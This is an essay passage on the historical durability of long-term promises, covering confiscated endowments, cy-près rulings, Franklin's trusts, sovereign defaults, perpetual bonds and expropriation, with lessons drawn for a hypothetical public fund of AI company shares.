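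The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took many waqf lands in the 1470s, but his son gave them back. His son could do this more easily than Mary could have, because Mehmed had mostly assigned the land to cavalrymen in return for service instead of selling it. The takeovers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries lasted. In 1826 Mahmud II put major waqfs under a new ministry, which let the government spend their surplus income on a modern army and administration. The waqfs still existed in law, and the mosques stayed open. Egypt went further after its 1952 revolution by abolishing family waqfs and dividing the property among those entitled to it. The government then took control of charitable waqfs and gave itself the power to redirect their income.

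Kuran's argument implies that if the designers of a long promise write rules to prevent purpose drift, those rules can leave an institution doing something nobody needs, which makes it easier to seize. But being useful is not enough protection, as the case of the French hospitals shows. Size also adds to the risk. The English, French and Ottoman states all turned to endowments when they needed money, and by then the endowments were among the largest stores of wealth in each country. Brody reports that Mexico's Catholic Church owned half the country's land by the 1850s, and President Benito Juárez took almost everything except the church buildings.

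### Who gets the money when an endowment grows

Courts can redirect a charitable gift when its original purpose has failed. This doctrine is called cy-près, from the French for "as near as possible". If a donor leaves money to treat a disease that later disappears, a judge may allow the trustees to treat a similar one. Judges have usually changed as little as they can. A related doctrine, deviation, lets them change how a charity is run while keeping its purpose.

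An endowment's growth can be as hard to deal with as its failure. In 1567 Sir Thomas Fulmerston left land worth £35 a year to support a preacher, a schoolmaster and poor people in Thetford, and his will allotted all £35. When the land came to yield £100 a year, judges had to decide who owned the other £65. They ruled in 1610 that it all belonged to the charity, which should first raise the stipends and then help more people. They reasoned that the poor would have borne the loss if the land had fallen in value. Other donors left their charities a fixed annual sum from their land, called a rent charge. These payments did not rise with the land's value, and inflation eroded them.

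The ruling didn't stop managers from keeping the growth. Anthony Trollope's novel *The Warden* (1855), which drew on real scandals, describes a medieval almshouse whose twelve residents each receive one shilling and fourpence a day, or about £292 a year in total, while the clergyman in charge gets £800. Christ's Hospital, a real charity, had an endowment for educating poor boys and girls, but in 1865 it was educating 1,100 boys and 25 girls, most of them middle-class.

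The Buck Trust is the modern version of the Thetford case. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million for the needy and other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. Shell then bought the oil company, and by the mid-1980s the trust was worth over $400 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, and the San Francisco Foundation, which ran the trust, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, arguing that Buck could not have foreseen such a fortune. The attorney general opposed the change. The judge refused it in 1986 because cy-près applies to purposes that have become impossible or impractical, and spending the money in Marin was neither.

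The decision protected Buck's wishes but kept the money from poorer people a few miles away. A fund of AI shares could face the same dispute on a much larger scale. If its founders name a narrow group of recipients and the shares rise fortyfold, outsiders will have a strong moral claim but probably no legal one. A clause that widens the group as the fund grows would avoid this, but the founders would have to write it before they knew how large the fund would become.

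The Barnes Foundation case had the opposite outcome. Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, left a great collection of modern paintings in a gallery outside Philadelphia and forbade anyone to move, lend or sell them. By 2002 the foundation was short of money, and its trustees asked to move the collection to the city centre, where other foundations had promised to help pay for a new building. In 2004 the judge criticised the attorney general's office for supporting the trustees instead of testing their case, but he approved the move later that year. Former students tried to reopen the matter, but the judge ruled that they had no standing to sue.

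The Barnes case shows that a charity's purpose has little protection when the trustees and the attorney general agree to change it, because usually nobody else can challenge the change in court. Many would call the result an improvement, since the new gallery hangs the pictures as Barnes arranged them and far more people can see them.

Governments can use cy-près too. In 1890 the US Supreme Court approved a plan to redirect property that Congress had confiscated from the Mormon Church over polygamy. Congress returned the property within six years, after the Church had given up polygamy.

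### Franklin's 200-year trusts

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship, and then lend out the repayments. Franklin calculated in his will that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave £31,000 to grow for another century. By then each fund would hold £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day, which the city and its state would share.

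When the trusts ended in 1990 and 1991, Philadelphia's held about $2.3 million and Boston's about $5 million. Suppose that each city took out the planned 100/131 of its fund halfway through. The annual return r then satisfies

$4,444 × (31/131) × (1 + r)²⁰⁰ = final value,

which gives about 4.3% for Boston and 3.9% for Philadelphia. American prices rose roughly twelvefold over the two centuries, or about 1.25% a year, so the real returns were about 3.0% and 2.6%.

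Boston's return was less than a percentage point below the 5% Franklin had assumed, yet the fund ended with little more than a quarter of the dollars he had forecast. Inflation reduced its value by even more. Eighteen million dollars in 1790 would have bought about as much as $216 million in 1990, so Boston's final sum had only about 2% of the purchasing power Franklin's forecast implied, and Philadelphia's had about 1%.

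Most of the loss came in the second hundred years. Boston's fund had reached about $391,000 by 1891, two-thirds of the forecast, and prices were somewhat lower than when the fund began. After that it still earned about 4% a year, but prices rose nearly 3% a year.

The loans caused much of the shortfall in returns. As factories replaced apprenticeships, fewer people qualified to borrow, and some borrowers failed to repay. The trustees went back to court "time and again", in Brody's words, to change restrictions that kept the money unproductive. Franklin had fixed the interest rate at 5%, which may have seemed prudent in 1790 but kept the funds from charging more when prices rose.

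Nobody seized either fund, both lasted until the date set in the will, and the first payout helped to found a technical school in Boston. But their record is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of compound growth over centuries, because the effect of a small error in the assumed rate of return grows every year.

Courts may not let a charitable fund build up for centuries before it is spent. In 1964 Pennsylvania's highest court considered a will that would have let about $50,000 grow to nearly $15 million for Masonic homes over 400 years. The judges made the income available straight away because they doubted that anyone could plan for social needs so far ahead.

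### Should an endowment last for ever?

The French economist Turgot made the classic case against perpetual endowments in an article for the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He argued that founders can't foresee what later generations will need, and that the people who run a foundation lose the founder's enthusiasm. He wrote that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, the living would have to knock the tombs down to find land to farm. Members of the French Assembly used similar arguments when they took the Church's property in 1789.

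John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, took a milder view. He thought the state should respect a founder's wishes for a limited time and then be free to redirect the money to something more useful. He also came to value endowments because they could pay for ideas that neither the government nor the majority would support.

Julius Rosenwald made a fortune at the retailer Sears and helped to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South. He objected that perpetual foundations become timid and bureaucratic, so he ordered his own fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, sixteen years after he died. Once a fund has spent all its money, its purpose can't change and no government can seize its assets.

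Few donors have followed him. *Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) cites a 1989 survey which found that 98.1% of American private foundations had no planned closing date. In 1969 Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting foundations to 25 years, but the Senate rejected the proposal.

Defenders of perpetuity reply that future problems may be as serious as today's, and that a foundation that spends more slowly can eventually give more. *Perpetuity or Bust*, by Mintz and Hagle, cites a study of market returns from 1950 to 1998 in which a foundation that spent 5% of its assets each year was giving more annually after 19 years than one that spent 6%. The timing depends mostly on the two spending rates, so it would be about the same in almost any market. The slower spender's total giving takes much longer to catch up, about 39 years with a steady real return of 5%. Critics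 answer that help may be worth more now, since early action can stop a problem from growing, and that future generations will probably have rich donors of their own.

Rosenwald's argument is strongest for problems that money can end, such as a shortage of schools. A fund meant to replace wages permanently could not support later generations if it closed after 25 years. It could give its shares to individuals instead, but many would sell them and leave none to their children. Mill's approach seems more suitable. The founders could fix who benefits and forbid anyone else to take the money, while letting each generation revise how the fund pays it out.

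As a compromise, American law lets foundations last forever but requires them to spend about 5% of their assets a year. This rule can slowly shrink foundations that invest cautiously. If a portfolio earns 3% a year after inflation and pays out 5%, its real value halves in about 34 years. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that foundations took more investment risk when interest rates fell, partly because the rule left them little choice.

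### The taxes of 2025

The United States has no recent history of seizing endowments, but it has begun to tax them more heavily. Gary (2019) notes in *Private Foundations and Spending Rules* that Congress put a 4% tax on foundations' investment income in 1969 to pay for closer supervision, but never set the revenue aside for that purpose. Congress later cut the rate, which has been 1.39% since 2020. Private universities with large endowments paid no such tax until a 2017 law imposed one of 1.4%.

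In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised both taxes sharply, to 21% for the richest universities and 10% for the largest foundations. The final Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, was milder, though some accounts still describe the House rates as law. It left the tax on foundations at 1.39%. For universities, it set rates of 1.4%, 4% and 8% depending on the size of the endowment per student, with the top rate starting above $2 million. It also exempted universities with fewer than 3,000 fee-paying students, which spared some small, rich colleges. The new rates apply to tax years that began after 2025.

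The table compares funds that earn 7% a year, all of it taxable, and pay nothing out.

| Tax on investment income | Who would pay it | Value after 100 years, compared with an untaxed fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39% | Foundations, under the final Act | 91% |
| 8% | The richest universities, under the final Act | 59% |
| 10% | The largest foundations, under the House bill | 52% |
| 21% | The richest universities, under the House bill | 25% |

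Real endowments would lose somewhat less, because they can delay the tax by keeping shares that have risen in value. But tax rates can rise quickly. The top rate for universities went from zero to 8% in eight years, and foundations avoided a similar increase only because the Senate dropped it. Congress would be at least as tempted to tax a public fund holding tens of billions of dollars in AI shares, unless so many voters received money from the fund that Congress was afraid to.

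## Government debt: centuries of promises to pay

Some borrowers have paid interest on the same loan for centuries, even though a government bond looks like a weaker promise than an endowment. An endowment's founder has given the assets away, while a government that borrows keeps the lender's money and promises to return it later. Creditors can rarely sue a state in its own courts unless it consents, and a foreign court can seize only what the state owns abroad.

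### Why a state repays

A state that defaults may find it hard to borrow again. Suppose a king owes £100,000, and that being able to borrow in future is worth £15,000 a year to him (the figures are invented). If he discounts the future at 10% a year, his credit is worth £15,000/0.10, or £150,000, so he does better to repay. But in a war he may lose his throne, and years he may not live to see matter less to him. If his discount rate rises to 20%, his credit is worth only £75,000, and he does better to default. Reputation therefore protects a debt D only while

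B/r > D,

where B is the yearly value of being able to borrow and r is the promiser's discount rate.

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, thought that reputation alone had seldom kept rulers honest, mainly because wars raise r. B can also fall. North and Weingast cite research on medieval kings, who mostly repaid their debts but turned on their old sources of money when a more plentiful one appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, adds from economic theory that a government that defaults can use the money it saves to buy insurance against bad years, paying in advance, and then may not need credit at all.

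Lenders can improve their chances of being repaid by gaining seats in the parliament that votes on the debt, or by having a particular tax pledged to their loan. England after 1688 is the standard example of both.

### England after 1688

The Stuart kings borrowed often and were unreliable about repaying. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. He paid the first year's interest but did not repay the principal, then stopped paying interest too. The lenders waited until 1628 for their money. They had little choice about lending, because the Crown obtained most of its loans by threats. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London, and in 1672 it stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. Lenders could not rely on judges to protect them, because the king could dismiss judges.

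In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, who took the throne on new terms. North and Weingast argue that these terms made the government's promises credible. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. The king could no longer raise money without Parliament or sack judges at will, and the fate of Charles I and James II gave him good reason to obey. In return, Parliament voted enough taxes to remove the usual motive for default.

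North and Weingast argue that Parliament didn't cheat the lenders itself because no single body could now act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, the Lords had to consent, and independent courts could enforce the government's agreements.

New financial arrangements strengthened the promise. Parliament began to pass a new tax with each long-term loan and reserve its revenue for the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to a £1.2 million loan became the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying interest on its old debt, the Bank would have had to stop payment too, and the government would have struggled to use the money it was then borrowing. From 1698 a separate fund covered any shortfall in the pledged taxes.

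Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute what the interest rates show. They found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. These findings suggest that the new constitution did not quickly persuade lenders that British debt was safe.

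Cox (2012) replies in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* that interest rates are a misleading test. Lenders who distrust a government mostly lend it less, because charging higher interest would make default more tempting. There was no long-term rate before 1693 because nobody would willingly lend to the Crown for long. England's long-term debt was zero from 1600 to 1693 and had reached £29.6 million by 1715.

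Cox also thinks North and Weingast credited the wrong veto. When a pledged tax brings in too little, a veto can't raise the missing money, and either the Crown or Parliament can cause a default by refusing to approve a new tax. Parliament instead gained the power to block new borrowing and cut off the king's income. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could soon withdraw was worth about 69% of the Crown's annual income under William and Mary, compared with 7% under James II.

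Stasavage looks at who held the vetoes in Parliament. Most members were landowners, who could have lowered their own land taxes by defaulting. Financiers held only 10–15% of the seats in the Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowners supported repayment in exchange for the financiers' support on religion and foreign policy. When the rival Tories took over the ministry and won a landslide in 1710, the government's borrowing costs rose, and Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November. The next year the government made holders of short-term navy debt exchange it for shares in the new South Sea Company. Stasavage's regression estimates that interest rates were about two percentage points lower under full Whig control of Parliament than under full Tory control, though it rests on a small number of loans.

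*Fiscal capacity and the risk of sovereign debt after the Glorious Revolution* (Seghezza, 2015) attributes the eventual fall in rates to a more mundane cause, a large increase in excise duties in the early eighteenth century.

VoxEU's *What really happened during the Glorious Revolution* concludes that North and Weingast got the mechanism wrong but the message right. That seems fair. The jump in long-term lending after 1693 is hard to explain without Parliament's new role, but the constitution didn't make the debt safe by itself. Lenders also needed enough tax revenue and political allies who wanted the debt paid. The Whig coalition is encouraging for a benefit-sharing promise because it suggests that the people owed money needn't be a majority, though they do need to matter to a party that can block a default.

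### Two centuries of defaults

Few countries have a record as good as Britain's after 1688. For *This Time Is Different* (2009), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff collected data on financial crises in 66 countries, in some cases going back to the Middle Ages. They counted at least 250 defaults on foreign debt and at least 68 on domestic debt between 1800 and 2009. Many countries have defaulted repeatedly. Spain has defaulted thirteen times, and France did so eight times before 1800. Greece has spent about half the time since its independence in default or renegotiating its debts.

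NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk* counts ten defaults by Mexico since the 1820s, or about one every nineteen years. That is a default risk of about 5% a year. A promise with a 90% chance of lasting two centuries would need a yearly risk about a hundred times lower.

But a default seldom ends the debt. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2019), in *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, measured how much lenders lost, using more than 266,000 monthly prices for 1,552 government bonds from 91 countries. All the bonds were in pounds or dollars and traded in London or New York between 1815 and 2016. The researchers also traced what creditors received in 313 debt restructurings, in which a government in difficulty swaps its old debt for new debt on worse terms. They define the creditors' loss, or haircut, as

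H = 1 − (present value of the new debt)/(present value of the old debt),

with the same interest rate used for both. Suppose a government owes £100 today and gives the lender a new bond that pays £100 in ten years and no interest. At an interest rate of 8%, the new bond is worth £46, so the haircut is 54%, even though the government still promises the full £100.

The average haircut was 44% and the median 39%. In more than half of the restructurings, the government kept the face value of the debt the same but made creditors wait longer or accept less interest, so it could still describe the debt as fully honoured.

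Despite these losses, a portfolio of all the bonds earned an average of 6.85% a year after inflation, about four percentage points more than British or American government bonds, because lenders charged for the risk in advance. For example, a lender might buy bonds from many risky governments at a yield of 8% when safe bonds yield 3%. If 4% of the bonds default each year and each default costs 44% of a bond's value, the lender loses about 1.8% a year to defaults and still earns 6.2%, more than twice the safe return. The safe bonds would be the better choice only if more than 11% of the risky ones defaulted every year.

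The real premium was larger than the losses alone would justify. One likely reason is that defaults come in waves, so lenders can't easily protect themselves by lending to many countries. More than 40% of the bonds by value were in default in the 1830s, in the 1870s and after the Great Depression.

The high average return leaves out 1974 to 1994, when most lending to governments took the form of bank loans and many borrowers defaulted. In an earlier study of ten countries, which Meyer and colleagues discuss, Peter Lindert and Peter Morton found a real return of only 2.5%, partly because Russia and Turkey had more weight in their sample. Someone who lent to only one country could also have done much worse than the average. Even after ten years, nearly a fifth of the single-country portfolios had lost money in real terms.

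The returns reflect lenders' pricing more than the safety of promises. After a default, lenders can charge a higher rate on the next loan, as they did with Argentina. It returned to the bond market in 2016, within months of settling its seventh default, sold a 100-year bond the next year, and was in default again by 2020. People who depend on a benefit-sharing promise can't charge a premium for the risk that someone will break it. If a government owed them a fixed payment forever and cut it by 44% in each of ten defaults, they would be left with 0.3% of the original payment.

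### Repudiation, inflation and conversion

Outright repudiation, in which a government declares that it owes nothing, is rare. Lenin's government cancelled Russia's foreign debts in 1918, and the Communist governments of China and Cuba did the same after their revolutions. Meyer and colleagues found only five other cases since 1815, and in each a government refused to pay the debts of a previous regime or a rival. Most of the repudiated debt stayed unpaid for more than a generation. Russian debt had been popular with French savers, and in 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what those savers had lost.

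These governments broke promises that earlier rulers had made, and several had fought those rulers. Concern for reputation does little to make a regime keep the promises of a predecessor it defines itself against, so any promise that has to outlast a change of regime is at risk.

The breakup of an empire can do almost as much damage to lenders. Austria-Hungary's creditors waited until the 1970s for a settlement and lost 98% on average.

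After the First World War, inflation wiped out almost all of Germany's domestic debt without the government repudiating it. The government owed its own citizens about 154 billion marks for the war and kept paying in marks while it printed more of them. When a new currency ended the inflation in November 1923, the entire debt was worth 15.4 pfennigs in pre-war money. A 1925 law restored a small part of the value, starting at 2.5% of the face amount. German rules had steered charitable foundations towards government bonds as safe investments, so the inflation ruined many foundations even though nobody seized their assets.

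Governments can only inflate away debts in their own currency. The losses that Meyer and colleagues measured therefore exclude this kind of inflation, because the only countries in their data that could print pounds or dollars were the two used as the safe comparison.

Lenders have tried to protect themselves with clauses that tie payment to something a government can't print. Until 1933 most American bonds promised payment in gold coin of a fixed weight. Congress cancelled these clauses in June 1933, and the following January President Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. John Perry, who owned a $10,000 government bond issued in 1918, sued for $16,931, the value of the promised gold in devalued dollars.

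The Supreme Court ruled against Perry in February 1935 by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise, but that Perry hadn't shown any loss, because he could not legally have kept or exported the gold and the dollar had not lost purchasing power. Consumer prices were about a tenth lower than in 1918, so Perry's $10,000 bought more than it had when the government borrowed it. Later that year Congress withdrew its consent to further lawsuits over the clauses. The case shows how little a legal right protects lenders when the debtor controls access to the courts.

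Britain's conversion of its War Loan in 1932 broke no promise. The government had borrowed the money at 5% in 1917 and had kept the right to repay it from 1929. The loan had grown to about £2 billion, more than a quarter of the national debt. By 1932 interest rates had fallen, and the Chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, offered holders a choice between cash and a new bond paying 3.5% with no final repayment date. He offered a small bonus to those who accepted the new bond quickly and promoted the conversion with a large patriotic campaign. Holders of about 92% of the loan accepted.

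The bondholders' income from the bonds fell by 30%. Prices had dropped since 1917, so the loss of purchasing power over the whole period was closer to 15%. Inflation later caused a greater loss. By the time the government repaid the new bonds in 2015, British prices had risen more than sixtyfold since 1932, so £100 bought what less than £2 had bought then.

The loan's terms favoured the borrower. When interest rates fell, the government could repay the loan and borrow again at a lower rate, but when they rose, holders of the new bonds couldn't demand their money back. Many other bonds called perpetual also let the borrower, but not the lender, choose when to end the loan.

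### What the oldest bonds still pay

In 1648 a Dutch water board, the Lekdijk Bovendams, sold a bond for 1,000 guilders to maintain a dike on the river Lek, and promised to pay interest for ever. Yale University bought the bond for its rare book library in 2003, paying €24,000, and in 2015 a curator travelled to the Netherlands to collect the interest. The payment was €136.20 (College Insurrection, *Yale gets interest from 1648 Dutch bond*, 2015) for twelve years (*Yale's Dutch water bond*, 2015), or €11.35 a year. At that rate, Yale would need more than 2,000 years to recover the price.

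The bond first paid 5%, or 50 guilders a year, and later reductions brought the rate down to 2.5%. Dutch prices have risen very roughly 25-fold since 1648. The fraction of the original purchasing power that still arrives each year is therefore

(25/50) × (1/25) = 2%.

The other famous case is consols, which the British government created in 1751 by combining several older loans. They paid 3% until 1888, when the Chancellor, George Goschen, used the government's right of repayment to cut the rate to 2.5% in two stages. The Treasury redeemed the last of them in 2015, after 264 years without a missed payment.

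| Bond and period | Yearly interest at the start | Yearly interest at the end | Rise in prices | Purchasing power left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch water board bond, 1648–2015 | 50 guilders | 25 guilders (€11.35) | about 25-fold | about 2% |
| £100 of consols, 1751–1914 | £3 | £2.50 | about twofold | about 42% |
| £100 of consols, 1751–2015 | £3 | £2.50 | about 200-fold | about 0.4% |
| £100 of War Loan, 1932–2015 | £3.50 | £3.50 | more than 60-fold | less than 2% |

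A family living on consols would have kept a useful income for more than 160 years. Almost all the loss in purchasing power came after 1914, when prices rose by nearly 5% a year on average. After a century and a half of punctual payments, a saver in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that the promise was about as safe as any in the world.

The water board has some advantages as a debtor. It protects land that will always need protection, and it can tax the landowners. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, the original board dates from 1323, and its successor, De Stichtse Rijnlanden, still operates in the province of Utrecht. The successor took on the old debts, and Euronext (2024) reports that it still pays interest on two other bonds, from 1638 and 1765.

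But the payments have also survived because they became so small. Honouring the 1648 bond costs the board €11.35 a year, far less than the good publicity is worth. If the interest had kept up with prices, each such bond would pay around €600 a year, and the board would have had more reason to repay the loan. The survival of a few tiny debts is therefore weak evidence that anyone would keep paying a large one for centuries.

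### Promising a share instead of a sum

A government can protect payments from inflation by linking them to a price index, as Britain has done with some of its bonds since 1981. This works as long as the index is accurate. From 2007, Argentina published inflation figures well below independent estimates, which reduced what it owed on its inflation-linked bonds.

Price indexing would also leave the public with a fixed amount of goods while the economy grew. A promise meant to replace wages needs to pay a share of output. Argentina has tried this too. In its 2005 debt restructuring, it gave creditors securities that paid out when the economy grew fast enough. The government later changed how it calculated growth, and the new figure for 2013 was too low to trigger a payment. In 2023 a judge in London ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The creditors could win because English law governed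 the securities and Argentina had agreed to let English courts hear disputes. A promise to share AI profits would need a definition of profit that the company can't change and a judge it doesn't appoint.

Reputation would help least when the sums are largest. If a windfall means an AI company no longer needs outside money, B in the formula above falls towards zero just as D, the amount the company owes the public, reaches its peak. A government that could live on taxes from a few AI companies would be in a similar position, since it would depend less on lenders and ordinary taxpayers.

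The Bank of England's founders partly solved this problem by making it hard for the government to cheat one group of creditors without hurting another group it still needed. American courts used the same idea against Argentina in 2012, when they barred it from paying the creditors who had accepted its restructuring unless it also paid those who had refused. Argentina chose to default on both groups in 2014, but a new government that wanted to borrow again settled two years later. An AI company could do the equivalent by paying the public the same way it pays its shareholders. If a public fund holds ordinary shares, the company can't pay its founders a dividend on theirs without paying the fund too, though it can still reward the founders with large salaries or cheap new shares.

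## Private property: when states take it and what holds them back

Ordinary shares can protect the public from the company that issued them, but a government can take everyone's shares at once. Governments have seized mines, oil fields and farms, much as they seized land from churches and charities, and in a few countries they have wiped out the whole stock market.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign investor gradually loses bargaining power to the host government. Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so it gets good terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it. As Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise it, the company's assets turn into "hostages", and the government imposes new conditions that range from higher taxes to complete expropriation.

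Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a copper mine that produces 100,000 tonnes a year (the figures are invented). Copper sells for $8,000 a tonne and costs the company $4,000 a tonne to produce, so the mine makes $400 million a year. The state takes a quarter of this in tax. If the state seized the mine, it would run it less efficiently, at $5,000 a tonne, and make $300 million a year. Since it already collects $100 million, it would gain $200 million a year, which is worth $2 billion at a discount rate of 10%. But the seizure would lead other investors to cancel projects worth $3.5 billion to the state, so it does better to leave the mine alone.

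Then the price of copper rises to $12,000 for good.

| Copper price | Tax rate | Yearly tax | Yearly profit if the state runs the mine | Value of seizing it | Value of lost investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 25% | $100 million | $300 million | $2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $12,000 | 25% | $200 million | $700 million | $5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $12,000 | 50% | $400 million | $700 million | $3 billion | $3.5 billion |

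A 50% rise in the price makes seizure two and a half times as valuable, and the state now does better to take the mine. In general, seizure pays when

[(p − cₛ) − τ(p − c)]Q/r > L,

where p is the price, c and cₛ are the costs per tonne under the company and the state, τ is the tax rate, Q is the yearly output, r is the discount rate and L is the value of the lost investment. In this example the choice tips at $10,000 a tonne.

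Whether the state should seize the mine now depends heavily on how long the windfall lasts. If the price were going to fall back after three years, seizure would be worth only about $2.7 billion, and the state should wait. A lasting rise might also attract more mining companies, which would increase L.

The last row of the table shows that if the contract had set a tax rate of 50% at high prices, the state would have had no reason to seize the mine, and the company would still have made more than it did before the price rose. A benefit-sharing promise could protect an AI company in the same way, and so could a government stake like those some people have proposed in the United States. But this protection works only if the government treats money paid to the public as its own gain.

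Governments may not weigh the costs and benefits to the whole country when they take property. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* tested whether they do so when choosing which firms to take, and found that politicians' self-interest explained the choices better. New mines take years to build, so most of the lost investment in the example would affect a later government.

### How often governments take foreign firms

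The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted more than 500 acts of expropriation in developing countries between 1960 and 1979. He treated all the foreign firms a government took in the same industry and the same year as one act. The count reached 83 in 1975 and had fallen to 17 by 1979. Michael Minor extended the count to 1992 and found few acts in the 1980s and none from 1987 on. A later series, which runs to 2006, shows takings rising again from the mid-1990s but staying far below the level of the 1970s.

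Kobrin estimates that governments took fewer than 5% of the foreign-owned firms in these countries over about twenty years. That is a risk of less than 0.3% a year, so the typical firm was fairly safe. Mining and oil companies were in much more danger, and takings tended to follow movements in mineral prices, as Vernon's argument would predict. The countries that expropriated after 1993 had a larger share of their foreign investment in natural resources than other countries did, which is surprising because one might expect mining companies to avoid them.

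The drop after 1975 doesn't prove that governments had become more trustworthy. Many had already taken the oil fields and mines they wanted. Kobrin also thought that governments had become better at taxing and regulating foreign firms, so they could get money from the firms without having to run them. His count leaves out firms' losses from taxes and regulation.

Governments seized fewer foreign firms during financial crises, at least between 1971 and 2006. Kings and revolutionaries, by contrast, seized endowments when money was short. This is probably because a government in crisis needs foreign investors to come back, while an endowment has nothing more to offer once its assets are gone. A public fund of AI shares would be in the same position as an endowment.

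### When a whole stock market disappears

The largest seizures of the twentieth century happened before Kobrin's count begins. Investors in Russian shares lost everything after the revolution of October 1917, and investors in Chinese shares effectively did too when the Communists won in 1949, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2019*. Shareholders don't always lose their property when an exchange closes. New York's exchange closed in 1914 because officials feared that foreigners would sell their shares and take the money home, as Taylor recounts in *The Nazis and the Stock Markets*, but it reopened that December.

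Studies that leave out the failed markets make shares look safer and more profitable than they were. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) uses share prices, excluding dividends, from 39 countries. From 1921 to 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, a dollar grows to about $23.50 at the American rate and to about $1.80 at the median.

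NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarises an earlier version of the study, which built a world index in several ways. An index that followed each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35% a year. When the researchers included the failed markets and assumed each had lost half its value, the rate fell to 4.74%. The gap is small because investors who held shares everywhere had little money in the markets that failed. But over two centuries, the lower rate would leave a fund with less than a third of what the higher rate would.

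The published version assumed a loss of 75% when a market disappeared for good. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue that the loss should be 100%, and that it should also apply to Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940. They reason that a share has no real purchasing power if the regime can strip its owner of every right. Dickens's rate of 0.07% a year was based only on Russia and China. Adding these three cases would raise it to about 0.19% and lower the chance of surviving 200 years from 87% to 69%.

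Białkowski and Ronn accept that a total loss is an upper bound. It is much too high for the average French shareholder, since most still owned their shares after the war. But the Nazis and the Vichy government systematically stripped Jewish owners of their property, which shows that one group of owners can lose everything even when the national average looks tolerable.

Shareholders can also lose heavily when nobody seizes anything. Japanese shares lost 98% of their dollar value between 1945 and 1949. *Stocks for the Long Run?* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021) simulated 30-year investments in one country's shares, using about 2,700 combined years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and closed exchanges. Investors lost money after inflation in 12.1% of cases, and in the worst 5%, a dollar shrank to 47 cents or less. Simulations based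 only on American data put the chance of a loss at 1.2%.

Starting a record at a convenient date causes a similar error. *Long-Run Asset Returns* (Chambers, Dimson and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of sixteen countries in which the standard records overstated returns by an average of three percentage points a year. Germany's standard record started in 1952 and Japan's in 1971, after the worst years.

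Leaving out a single company can also distort the record. An influential history of American returns omitted the Second Bank of the United States, which made up almost 30% of the stock market at its peak in the 1830s. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its federal charter and moved the government's deposits elsewhere. The Bank carried on under a state charter, but its shares fell from $120 to $1.50 as it failed in the financial panic that followed. Bad management also contributed to the failure. A fund that held only the Bank's shares would have lost almost everything, and a constitutional ban on seizure wouldn't have helped, because Jackson never confiscated any shares.

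### Compensation clauses and land reform

Many constitutions require the state to pay for property it takes. The US Constitution promises "just compensation", and courts regularly enforce this when a government wants land for a road. Such clauses face a harder test when a large majority wants to take something valuable without paying for it.

In 1971, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to amend the constitution and nationalise the big American-owned copper mines. The amendment let President Salvador Allende deduct past "excess profits" from the compensation, and he set the deduction so high that the owners of the largest mines were due nothing. The military government that overthrew him in 1973 paid them some compensation but kept the mines. India weakened the compensation clause in its constitution in stages from 1951, partly to protect land reform from the courts, and in 1978 it removed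 property from its list of fundamental rights.

South Africa's constitution did protect property owners, at least for a time. The governing party wanted to amend it to allow expropriation without compensation, a proposal Moore (2018) examined in *Whether expropriation without compensation would violate SA's treaty or international law obligations*. In 2021 the amendment won a majority in Parliament but fell short of the two-thirds it needed. That requirement slowed the change, but lawmakers achieved part of it through an ordinary law, which President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025. The law lets the state pay nothing in some cases where this is "just and equitable".

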